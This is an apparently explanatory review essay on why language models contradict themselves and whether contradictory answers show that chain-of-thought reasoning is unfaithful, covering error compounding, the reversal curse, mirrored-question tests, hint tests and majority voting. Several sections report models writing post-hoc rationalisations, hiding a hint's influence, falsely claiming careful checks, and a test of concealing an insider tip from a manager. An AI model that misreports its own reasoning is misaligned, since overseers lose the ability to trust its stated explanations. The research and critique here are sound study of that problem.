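A model that reasons before answering doesn't have to guess first. Reasoning first eliminated the errors about senators, and it cut errors to at most 10% for primes and at most 30% for flights. Where errors remained, an early mistake in the reasoning usually led to others.

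*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows a related effect in long tasks. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward from earlier turns did not count against it.

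Models made more new errors when their earlier replies contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models did this too, and telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply performed equally well whether their earlier answers were right or wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason.

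Models can correct themselves too, but stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that strong models' errors are harder to correct. After correction, about 5% of the strongest model's answers were still wrong, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. In agent tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions.

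### How errors add up over 100 steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, its probability of completing n steps without error is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that probability is 0.37 for 100 steps. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to find the number of steps at which the probability of success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long.

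Neither assumption holds exactly, and the result depends on how they fail.

| What happens over 100 steps | Chance of finishing with no uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| 1% errors at every step, independent | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% |
| The same, but the model corrects half of its errors in time | 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 61% |
| No errors on half of the tasks, 2% per step on the other half | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 57% |
| 1% errors until the first one, 5% afterwards | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% |
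| Error rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% | 13% |

If the model corrected only a sixth of its errors, roughly the rate of the strongest model above, the result would be 43%. In the third row, the average error rate is still 1%, but the errors are clustered in fewer tasks, so more tasks have none. In the fourth row, the model makes more errors after its first, as in self-conditioning. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, but it makes flawed runs worse and harder to correct.

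*Beyond pass@1* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion about clustering. It reports that agents' success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positively correlated errors. But at a fixed error rate, positive correlation makes a flawless run more likely, so an error rate that rises during the task, as in the last row, is a better explanation. The paper's formula for failure probability also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it exceeds 1 for long enough tasks.

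Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the 37% figure is especially misleading when the steps are single tokens, because only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant text. If 9 tokens out of 100 matter and each has a 1% error rate, all nine are right 91% of the time. But this result requires most errors to fall on the other 91 tokens, where they are harmless. If errors still average one per 100 tokens but all fall on the nine that matter, each of those has an error rate of 11%, and all nine are right only 35% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues present no new measurements and acknowledge that nobody has measured these rates together.

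Results on real tasks don't clearly show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is the same for each minute the task would take a human. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would then be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter of that length. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord replaced the constant rate with one that falls during a task.

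*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates by task length can't establish this. The third row of the table shows why. After 100 steps, 88% of the runs still free of errors are on tasks where the model makes none, so the risk appears to have fallen, though it never changed on any task. Running each task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, because runs of the same task agree more often if tasks differ in difficulty. Using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Zhao finds evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models. That finding relies on assumptions the data can't verify, and in a newer data release it depends on how METR obtained the human working times.

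The calculation gives the chance of at least one error, while the expected number of errors grows only in proportion to length. At 1% per step, 100 steps contain one error on average and 200 contain two. Compounding is therefore compatible with the roughly linear growth of contradictions in long stories, but the calculation doesn't give the share of errors that become contradictions.

### Losing track of distant text

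A model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score of s and the other n − 1 tokens have a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1).

A token with a score of 6.9 gets half of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 1% among 100,000. It would need a score of 11.5 to get half of the weight there.

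*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* calls this crowding and names two other problems. Training data contains few very long texts, so models learn less about using distant positions, and the signals that encode a token's position become less distinct over long distances. Models partly avoid crowding by giving most of the text little attention. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which Llama-3 put 96% of its attention on about 1% of the tokens. They also describe the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models rely too much on the beginning and end of their input. A model may therefore be more likely to overlook a detail from the middle of a novel than one from the first page.

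The running-total experiment separates the effect of distance from that of self-conditioning. Even when all the earlier replies were correct, small models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. A hundred turns is still short compared with a novel, but the judge model in Wan and Chen's tests could detect planted contradictions across 100,000 words. Finding a conflict with a distant fact is easier when a model is told to look for one than when it is busy writing, so a model that detects contradictions well may still contradict itself.

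Huang, Sun and colleagues also blame distance for the contradictions in their guessing game, suggesting that recent questions override earlier ones. Restating the object at every question should have prevented this, but most games still ended in a contradiction. Distance also can't explain why two neighbouring sentences conflict, or why a model gives different answers in two short conversations.

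### Wording and the direction of a fact

A fact learned in training isn't in the model's input, so the question has to trigger its recall. The paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues suggest that some wordings do this better than others. In Yoon and colleagues' questions, the word "not" weakened retrieval of the original answer.

Wording can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't have to recall any facts. Shkolnikov had models play a trader who had acted on an insider tip and had to answer a manager's question about it. The prompt stated whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the question had a positive form, Gemma 4's lean towards concealing the tip was 59 percentage points stronger if the manager didn't know than if she did. When the question had a negative form, the difference was only 8 points. The prompt contained all the relevant facts, so the form of the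 question must have changed how the model used them.

The reversal curse is a more specific failure, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. Berglund and colleagues, who named the effect in 2023, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Celebrities are mentioned in far more texts than their parents are, which could explain part of the gap, but the effect also appeared when the researchers trained models on invented facts stated in only one order.

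This probably happens because training teaches a model to predict later words from earlier ones. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes a model more likely to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not the son's name after the mother's. If the sentence is in the prompt, a model can usually reverse it. Developers can include facts in both orders in the training data, and current models can search the web or go through likely candidates before answering. The 2023 figures are therefore weak evidence of how often users encounter the problem today. But the likely cause remains, because most models still learn by predicting the next token.

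The reversal curse mostly produces gaps in a model's knowledge. If a model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but then says it doesn't know who her son is, its answers don't conflict, though they would if it said that she has no son.

### Whether a model has beliefs that could conflict

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot plays characters, and that only the characters have beliefs. Suppose a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. A person who said this would have a false belief, but on their view the model is playing a knowledgeable assistant from a time before Argentina's win. Similarly, a person who says that a bridge opened in 1932 and later says 1934 may have forgotten, changed their mind or lied, all of which require beliefs. A model's contradictory outputs would instead come from two different characters,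 or from one character played badly.

Other philosophers have less demanding standards for belief. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. By this standard, a model can believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, since attributing that belief to it predicts its answers to many questions. But if a model's answers on some subject conflict often enough, no set of beliefs predicts them well. Its contradictions then count against its having beliefs on that subject, rather than showing that its beliefs are inconsistent.

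Interpretability researchers look for beliefs inside the model. Shkolnikov cites Burns and colleagues, who recovered knowledge from models' internal activity. He also cites Mendozza and Søgaard, who report internal representations that track truth and affect the output when researchers alter them. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study that recovered the correct answer from a model's intermediate layers in more than 80% of the cases where the output was wrong. If a model can hold the right information and still give a wrong output, its text can contradict itself even when the information is consistent. But a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so these results are stronger when altering the representation changes the answer.

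Sampling can create a similar gap. Shkolnikov showed his two models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Even when a model gave the correct answer a higher probability, random sampling could select the false one. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false. Such a response contradicts the log, but it doesn't show that the model gave the false answer the higher probability.

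The two positions lead to different predictions. If a model has beliefs, its representation of a fact should stay the same across wordings and roles, and altering that representation should change the answers to linked questions. If a researcher could change the model's internal count of the juggler's golf balls from eight to six, the model should then say that three of them are blue. If the model only plays characters, the change might hold for one character or wording and disappear in another, and linked answers would agree mainly when the earlier answer was in the text.

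The evidence so far is mixed. In tool-use experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, altering one internal decision also changed the reasoning that followed, as changing a belief would, though this happened within a single response. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became almost fully consistent when Andrews and Sarkar asked for them all in one query, which fits the view that the consistency came from the text in the model's context rather than from a stored set of beliefs.

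The guessing games are weaker evidence against beliefs than they seem, because the model has to make an arbitrary choice that nothing in the prompt or training data determines. Someone who can't keep an imagined number in mind can still believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Similarly, a model may believe this about Madrid but have no belief about a date for which it gives three different answers.

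## Whether contradictory answers show that stated reasoning is unfaithful

Some researchers treat contradictory answers as evidence that a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, in the sense that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Their test puts two mirrored questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and its reverse, to the model in separate conversations. If the model answers yes to both, the argument runs as follows:

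1. A faithful explanation states the process that produced the answer.
2. That process, applied to the mirrored question, would give the compatible answer.
3. The model gives an incompatible answer.
4. So at least one of the two explanations doesn't state the process that produced its answer.

The conclusion matters to anyone who relies on a model's stated reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chain of thought make central claims that fail if the reasoning is unfaithful.

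### Mirrored questions about obscure facts

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues ran this test on 16 models in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026), counting different reasoning settings of one model separately. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Of the 29 sets of questions, 18 are about latitude or longitude, and the rest are about properties such as area, release date and page count. The researchers chose obscure places, people and works, so the results don't show how often models contradict themselves about familiar ones.

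Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step, with random sampling. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. Since the correct answers are opposite, this means that at least 15 of the 20 answers are the same.
- Across all questions that compare the same property in the same way, the model leans towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points, for instance by answering yes 55% of the time.
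- The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against this lean.

One of their main examples comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. The researchers asked the model 200 times whether the river is south of the salt flat, and it correctly said no 198 times (99%). They also asked 200 times whether the salt flat is south of the river, and it wrongly said no 126 times, so its accuracy was at most 37%. The gap of at least 62 points meets the first criterion. The second requires that at least 55% of the model's answers to all such "south of" questions about natural features are no. If they are, the pair also meets the third, because the model did worse on the question whose answer is yes.

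The rates ranged from 0.04% of pairs (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. With a much larger budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 12 such pairs. The short-budget version declined to answer more often, and a model can't contradict itself when it declines. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models still give conflicting answers to reformulated questions, as GPT-5.4-mini did in Gu and Chen's tests, but those tests compared only the answers.

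Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern "implicit post-hoc rationalisation", meaning that the model has an unstated preference for yes or no and writes reasoning to justify it. The justification takes two main forms:

- Changed facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes both when asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It always gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages, but it usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 in the first case and always about 600 in the second.
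- Switched arguments. The same model, comparing the locations of two Californian postcodes, sometimes argued that postcode numbers rise from west to east. When the question was reversed, it sometimes argued that they rise from east to west.

In a third form, "answer flipping", the model gives the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its final yes or no. This isn't rationalisation, because the reasoning points to the other answer. The paper calls flipping less prevalent, but in its tables it occurs in at least half of the unfaithful pairs for seven of the 16 models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, 94% of the unfaithful pairs showed flipping and 14% showed changed facts.

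### Whether the answers really conflict

The third premise fails if the questions are ambiguous. Suppose Gemini counts one place as south of another only if it has a lower latitude and lies in the same part of the world. Then it was right to answer no to both questions about the Ajay River, because the river fails the first condition and the salt flat fails the second. Gemini gave similar reasons. In one response, it wrote that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and in the other, that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense. Both explanations could be faithful accounts of a single rule. Gemini can't have followed this rule every time, since it didn't say no in 37% of its answers to the second question, but the paper's leading example is still weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it first appears.

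Arcuschin and colleagues ran two controls for this problem. In one, they allowed the models to answer "N/A" if neither yes nor no was clearly right. In the other, they compared latitudes only between places with almost the same longitude, and longitudes only between places with almost the same latitude, which rules out the interpretation above. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful pairs. The last column covers only locations, so it is not directly comparable with the first.

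| Model | Main test | "N/A" allowed | Aligned locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 12.81 | 9.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 4.76 | 4.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | – | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 1.03 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.06 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 | – | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | – | 0.00 |

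Ambiguous questions might explain most of the results for the strongest models, but they clearly don't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguous questions and still judged 2% of them ambiguous. For nine of the 16 models, less than 2% of pairs were unfaithful.

Some of the published examples also support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself about whether the city of Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad, but Mérida covers 27 or 59 square kilometres depending on the source, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-4o described Zhao E as a Han dynasty warrior when asked one question and usually as a Song dynasty poet when asked the other, but the name can refer to several people. GPT-4o also answered one question correctly ten times out of ten and the other seven times out of ten, so by these counts the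 pair doesn't meet the first criterion.

The filter greatly affects the measured rate of unfaithfulness. An early workshop version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reported rates of 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. The current version reports 1.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%. Arcuschin and colleagues fairly present the drop as progress in isolating real unfaithfulness, but it also means that most of the pairs first counted as unfaithful were probably ambiguous.

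Chance could also undermine the third premise. A model that answered at random, with a 60% chance of yes, would answer yes at least 15 times out of 20 and meet all three criteria on about 13% of pairs, almost exactly GPT-4o-mini's rate. Its explanations might still be unfaithful, but chance would determine which pairs it failed on.

The data rule this out as the main cause. If the models were guessing in this way, using five answers per question instead of ten would raise the rate from 13% to 17%. When Arcuschin and colleagues used five, the rates changed by an average of 0.4 percentage points and never by more than 1.2. For the eight models with the lowest rates, they also collected 100 answers to each question in the unfaithful pairs, and an average of 76% of the pairs still met the criteria. The true rates are not necessarily a quarter lower, because some pairs that had just missed the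 threshold might have met it with more answers.

### Whether one process produced both answers

The second premise has a gap because the model may have used a different process to answer the mirrored question, even if the process behind the first answer would have given a compatible answer. Each explanation could then accurately describe the process behind its own response.

Arcuschin and colleagues themselves raise the most plausible version of this objection, which is that changing the wording of a question can change which facts a model recalls. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have recalled 800 pages in one conversation and 600 in the other, and based each answer on comparing that number with 700. They concede that they have not definitively established the direction of causality, but offer three replies.

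Their first reply is that the errors are systematic. A model often gives the right value for one question and a wrong value for the other, and the error always supports the same answer. This is good evidence that something about the question influences which facts the model gives. It doesn't show that the model chose yes first and then produced a fact to support it, because the wording might directly make a high or low number more likely.

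The second reply concerns pairs in which the model switched arguments without changing the facts. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs were of this kind. The paper says that differences in recall can't explain them. That is true of recalling facts, but if wording can affect which facts the model recalls, it can also affect which arguments it recalls. In a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, so the reply doesn't apply to them.

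The third reply comes from probes that Arcuschin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it read the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. The probes were trained to predict how often the model says yes to questions of that type. For types left out of training, the best probe explained 67% of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because it is the best result from many layers and positions. Also, 18 of the 29 sets of questions concern latitude or longitude, so leaving out one set of "south of" questions still leaves several very similar ones in the training data.

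Being able to detect a model's lean toward yes or no in advance is also consistent with both explanations. If the wording of a question determines which facts the model recalls, and those facts lead to more yeses, a probe could predict the yeses from the wording. A better test would be to strengthen or weaken the lean directly inside the model and check whether the facts in its reasoning change too. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest a similar experiment as a next step.

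*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" only for cases where the answer is determined before the chain of thought. Gemini leaned toward no on the question about the salt flat, but it gave that answer only 63% of the time, so the question alone had not determined its answer.

The second premise would also fail if the model used a random process and reported it accurately. A model that hasn't learned when a film came out might guess a date, write the guess down and compare it correctly. Two such guesses would sometimes lead to contradictory answers, even though both explanations would be accurate.

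One of the paper's examples can be used to test this idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, answered yes in 25 of 25 attempts when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than the film *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked the reverse, it answered yes in 23 of 25. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but it dated the other film before 1999 in the first case and after 1999 in the second. If its guess didn't depend on the question, the two shares of yes would add up to about 100%, because any date that makes one answer yes makes the other no. They add up to 192%. When the researchers asked only for the film's date, the model gave a year after 1999 eight times out of ten. If it had guessed the same way when comparing the films, it would have said yes to the first question only about a fifth of the time.

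The direction of the question must have influenced the date. The model expressed uncertainty about the date in 32% of its reasoning traces, but in none of its answers to the user.

### False explanations and incomplete ones

The first premise is ambiguous, because a faithful explanation might have to state the whole process or only its main parts. Barez and colleagues take the second view. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer, even if it leaves out most of the computation.

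An explanation can fall short of this by being false or incomplete. It is false if it describes a process that didn't take place. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains the incorrect hint that these add up to 32. If the model copies the number from the hint but writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" as though it had done the sum, its explanation is false. An explanation is incomplete if the steps it describes did produce the answer but it leaves out something important.

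Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning that hides the influence of a hint, which they call "actively misleading", from reasoning that leaves out a mental shortcut, which they call "lossy, not false". One of their examples of a shortcut is hard to classify. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. If it never carried a digit, this description is false as well as incomplete.

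Most of the debate about this distinction concerns hint tests. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, select the cases where the model changes its answer to match, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran such a test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. They argue that many of these explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, some of the answers changed, up to 60% in one setting. The reasoning had therefore influenced those answers, even though it never mentioned the hint.

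Zaman and Srivastava also sampled more responses. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from the model Gemma 3 4B would mention it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model leaves the hint out to save space. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would still mention it 89% of the time. A user normally reads one response, and at that rate it would leave the hint out 87% of the time. For two less obvious kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

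The results also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the cases where one influenced it, compared with 39% in an earlier study of the same model. The paper attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint could influence a model's answer without making any single reasoning step false. The hint might subtly bias the reasoning, with the effect building up over the chain and mostly going unmentioned. Each step would actually contribute to the answer, and none would seem absurd without the hint, but together they would tend towards the suggested answer.

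The lean in the mirrored questions could work the same way. With *Taal*, the model may actually have compared two dates and answered accordingly, but its explanation leaves out that the question had influenced one of the dates. The phrase "I believe it was released in 1990" is also misleading, since it presents a guess as a memory. So a systematic contradiction shows that at least one explanation is missing something important, but it doesn't show that the stated steps played no part.

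nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, warns against a similar leap. He accepts that models' reasoning doesn't always reflect how they solved a problem, but thinks people wrongly conclude that there is no use in reading it.

### Illogical shortcuts in mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithful reasoning within single answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only correct responses. A language model then searched these responses for steps that were essential to the argument and clearly illogical but not acknowledged as such, and the researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

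One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a single set of numbers, which didn't work. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" showed there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model agreed that this deduction was invalid.

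The researchers infer that the written steps did not lead to the answer, but in this case they might have. A student who found a solution for n = 1, failed once with n = 2 and then guessed would write much the same thing. If the model did this too, only its claim of a careful examination is false. Its later verdict shows that it can recognise the error when asked, as GPT-4 often could in the snowballing tests, but does not show that it represented the step as an error when it wrote it.

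The shortcuts are also unlikely to be random slips. When the researchers generated new responses to the problems that had produced shortcuts, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. Shortcuts appeared even on an exam held after the models' training data ended, so memorised solutions can't explain all of them. For all three developers tested, the models that reason at length used shortcuts less often than those that don't.

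### Whether such tests measure faithfulness at all

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that the common tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the outputs without examining the process inside the model. They conclude that the tests measure consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could produce its answers in one way and its explanations in another, and the two could still agree. When Parcalabescu and Frank applied several tests to the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests often gave different results.

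Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that hides random parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the number 16 strongly affects a model's answer to the juggler problem but hardly affects its explanation, the score is low. They consider this a measure of consistency too, and say that finding a true measure of faithfulness remains an open problem.

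In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) reply that changing the input does reveal something about the model's process, because if the output changes too, the process must depend on the part of the input that changed. Researchers can then check whether the explanation reflects that dependence.

Siegel and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B the sentence "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and asked whether it implies the claim that the horses are scrawny, contradicts that claim, or does neither. The model gave "neither" a probability of 75% and "contradicts" 24%. After the researchers inserted the word "joyous" before "horses", the probability of "contradicts" rose to 94%. The model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. Its logic was poor, but it correctly named the word that changed its prediction.

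An explanation that repeats the whole input will always mention the right word, so checking for a mention isn't enough. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation between how much an inserted word shifts the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers afterwards, the correlation was 0.41 on the kind of task described above and only 0.08 on a set of common-sense questions, where the explanations repeated much of the input. They add that looking inside the model isn't guaranteed to work either, since one well-known method for finding what a model knows often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

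The reply is correct but limited. Swapping X and Y in a question is also a change to the input, and the results for GPT-4o-mini show that its answers depend on order and wording more than they should. Neither explanation in a pair mentions this. But the swap can't show whether the wording affected the answer through the stated steps, which would make the explanation incomplete, or bypassed them, which would make it false. Parcalabescu and Frank are right here that comparing outputs doesn't settle whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

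Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness is harder to defend. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same claim about their own test. A model asked whether one event came before another, and then asked the reverse, might write both times, "I don't know either date, so I'm picking yes at random." Its answers contradict each other, but both explanations may be accurate. The same is true of a model that admits to favouring yes, or one that recalls different page counts on different days and reports each of them. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model could use the same parameters for its answers and its explanations and still give contradictory answers.

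Faithful reasoning must produce consistent answers only if the model uses the same process for both questions and that process always gives the same result. A contradiction is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness, but its strength depends on how well it rules out explanations in which the stated reasoning is faithful. The *Taal* example is strong evidence because the dates change with the question. A single pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence because random sampling could have produced it.

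### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into the reasoning, cut it short, reworded it or replaced it with filler. They found that smaller models' reasoning was often more faithful than that of larger models, likely because a more capable model can solve an easy problem without writing out the steps.

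In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) turn this idea into three requirements. They treat a response as a path from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A.

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer. Given C, little uncertainty about A remains, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds nothing to the reasoning. Once C is known, P provides almost no further information about A, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
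- Necessity: the model uses the reasoning. Changing C changes A.

In the juggler problem, "8 / 2 = 4" is sufficient for the answer 4. If the model would still answer 4 after someone changed the line to "8 / 2 = 3", the line wasn't necessary.

Jia, Benton and Easley tested several ways of measuring these properties on cases where two models had changed their answers to follow a hint. According to four model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of its cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54%. The measures based on entropy and on the answer's sensitivity to each part of the text ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. One measure of necessity, which blocks the model's access to its reasoning and records how far its answer shifts, gave the opposite ranking. That result is a reason for caution, while the correct rankings are only weak evidence for the other measures, because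 a useless measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

The response in the *Taal* example could also meet all three requirements even though the question had influenced the date in its reasoning. The written dates are enough to determine the answer, the prompt adds nothing because the reasoning restates the question, and changing 1990 to 2013 would presumably change the answer. The requirements would miss the question's influence because it passed through the written steps. Mirrored questions can expose this kind of influence, and tests of dependence can expose steps that don't affect the answer, so neither can replace the other.

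Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, also measure dependence between the steps. A strong language model first marks which earlier steps each step needs as support. The researchers then measure how much the tested model's prediction of each step, and of the answer, relies on those supporting steps (D₂) and how much more it relies on all the other earlier steps (D₁). Unfaithfulness is the share that the stated support doesn't explain:

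unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If the earlier steps provide 1 bit of information about the final answer, and the supporting step accounts for 0.95 bits of that, the answer's unfaithfulness is 5%.

To check the measure, Liu, Zhang and Lei gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, said that an expert had approved that answer, and instructed the model not to mention this. The measured unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems, from 2.9% to 6.2% on another, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. These increases are small but in the expected direction. Some of the remaining dependence may be harmless, for instance if a step only copies the phrasing of an earlier one.

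They found that unfaithful answers tended to be uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This may partly follow from the definition. If a model is almost certain of its answer from the supporting step alone, the other steps can change its prediction only slightly, so D₁ is close to 0.

Unfaithfulness had no clear association with whether the answer was correct. One statistic for this association is the chance that a random wrong answer is more unfaithful than a random correct one, minus the chance that it is less unfaithful. For Qwen3-30B's answers, it was −0.12 on both sets of mathematics problems and 0.25 on the other questions. By this measure, the correctness of an answer doesn't show whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

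Human annotators found a much closer connection in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They labelled the reasoning as unfaithful for 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 correct ones (23%). But they could see only the text, and the signs of unfaithfulness they used included skipped steps and contradictions. Such flaws also lead to wrong answers, so the labels probably measure the quality of the reasoning as well as its faithfulness. Even so, the annotators considered the reasoning faithful for nearly half of the wrong answers.

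Mirrored questions can't measure unfaithfulness behind correct answers, because a pair counts as unfaithful only if the model does much worse on one question than on the other. A model that answers both correctly every time is never counted as unfaithful, whatever reasons it gives. The low rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that these models seldom contradict themselves on such questions, but they don't show how faithful the rest of their reasoning is.

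## Whether consistent answers are more likely to be true

If a model writes in one answer that a bridge opened in 1932 and in another that it opened in 1934, at least one answer is false, and both may be. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs. If the model answers 1932 both times, a reader can't infer from logic alone when the bridge opened.

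Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is right, but how strong depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, and gives the same answer five times out of five on 90% of those. If it also does this on 10% of the questions it gets wrong, an answer repeated five times has a 95% chance of being right (0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03)). If it does this on 60% of them, the chance is 78% (0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18)), not much better than the model's overall accuracy of 70%.

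### When a majority vote helps

Wang et al. (2023), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over the answers from several chains of thought. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several ways to reach its one correct answer, so correct chains should agree. Voting raised accuracy by 3.9 to 17.9 percentage points on five benchmarks. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain.

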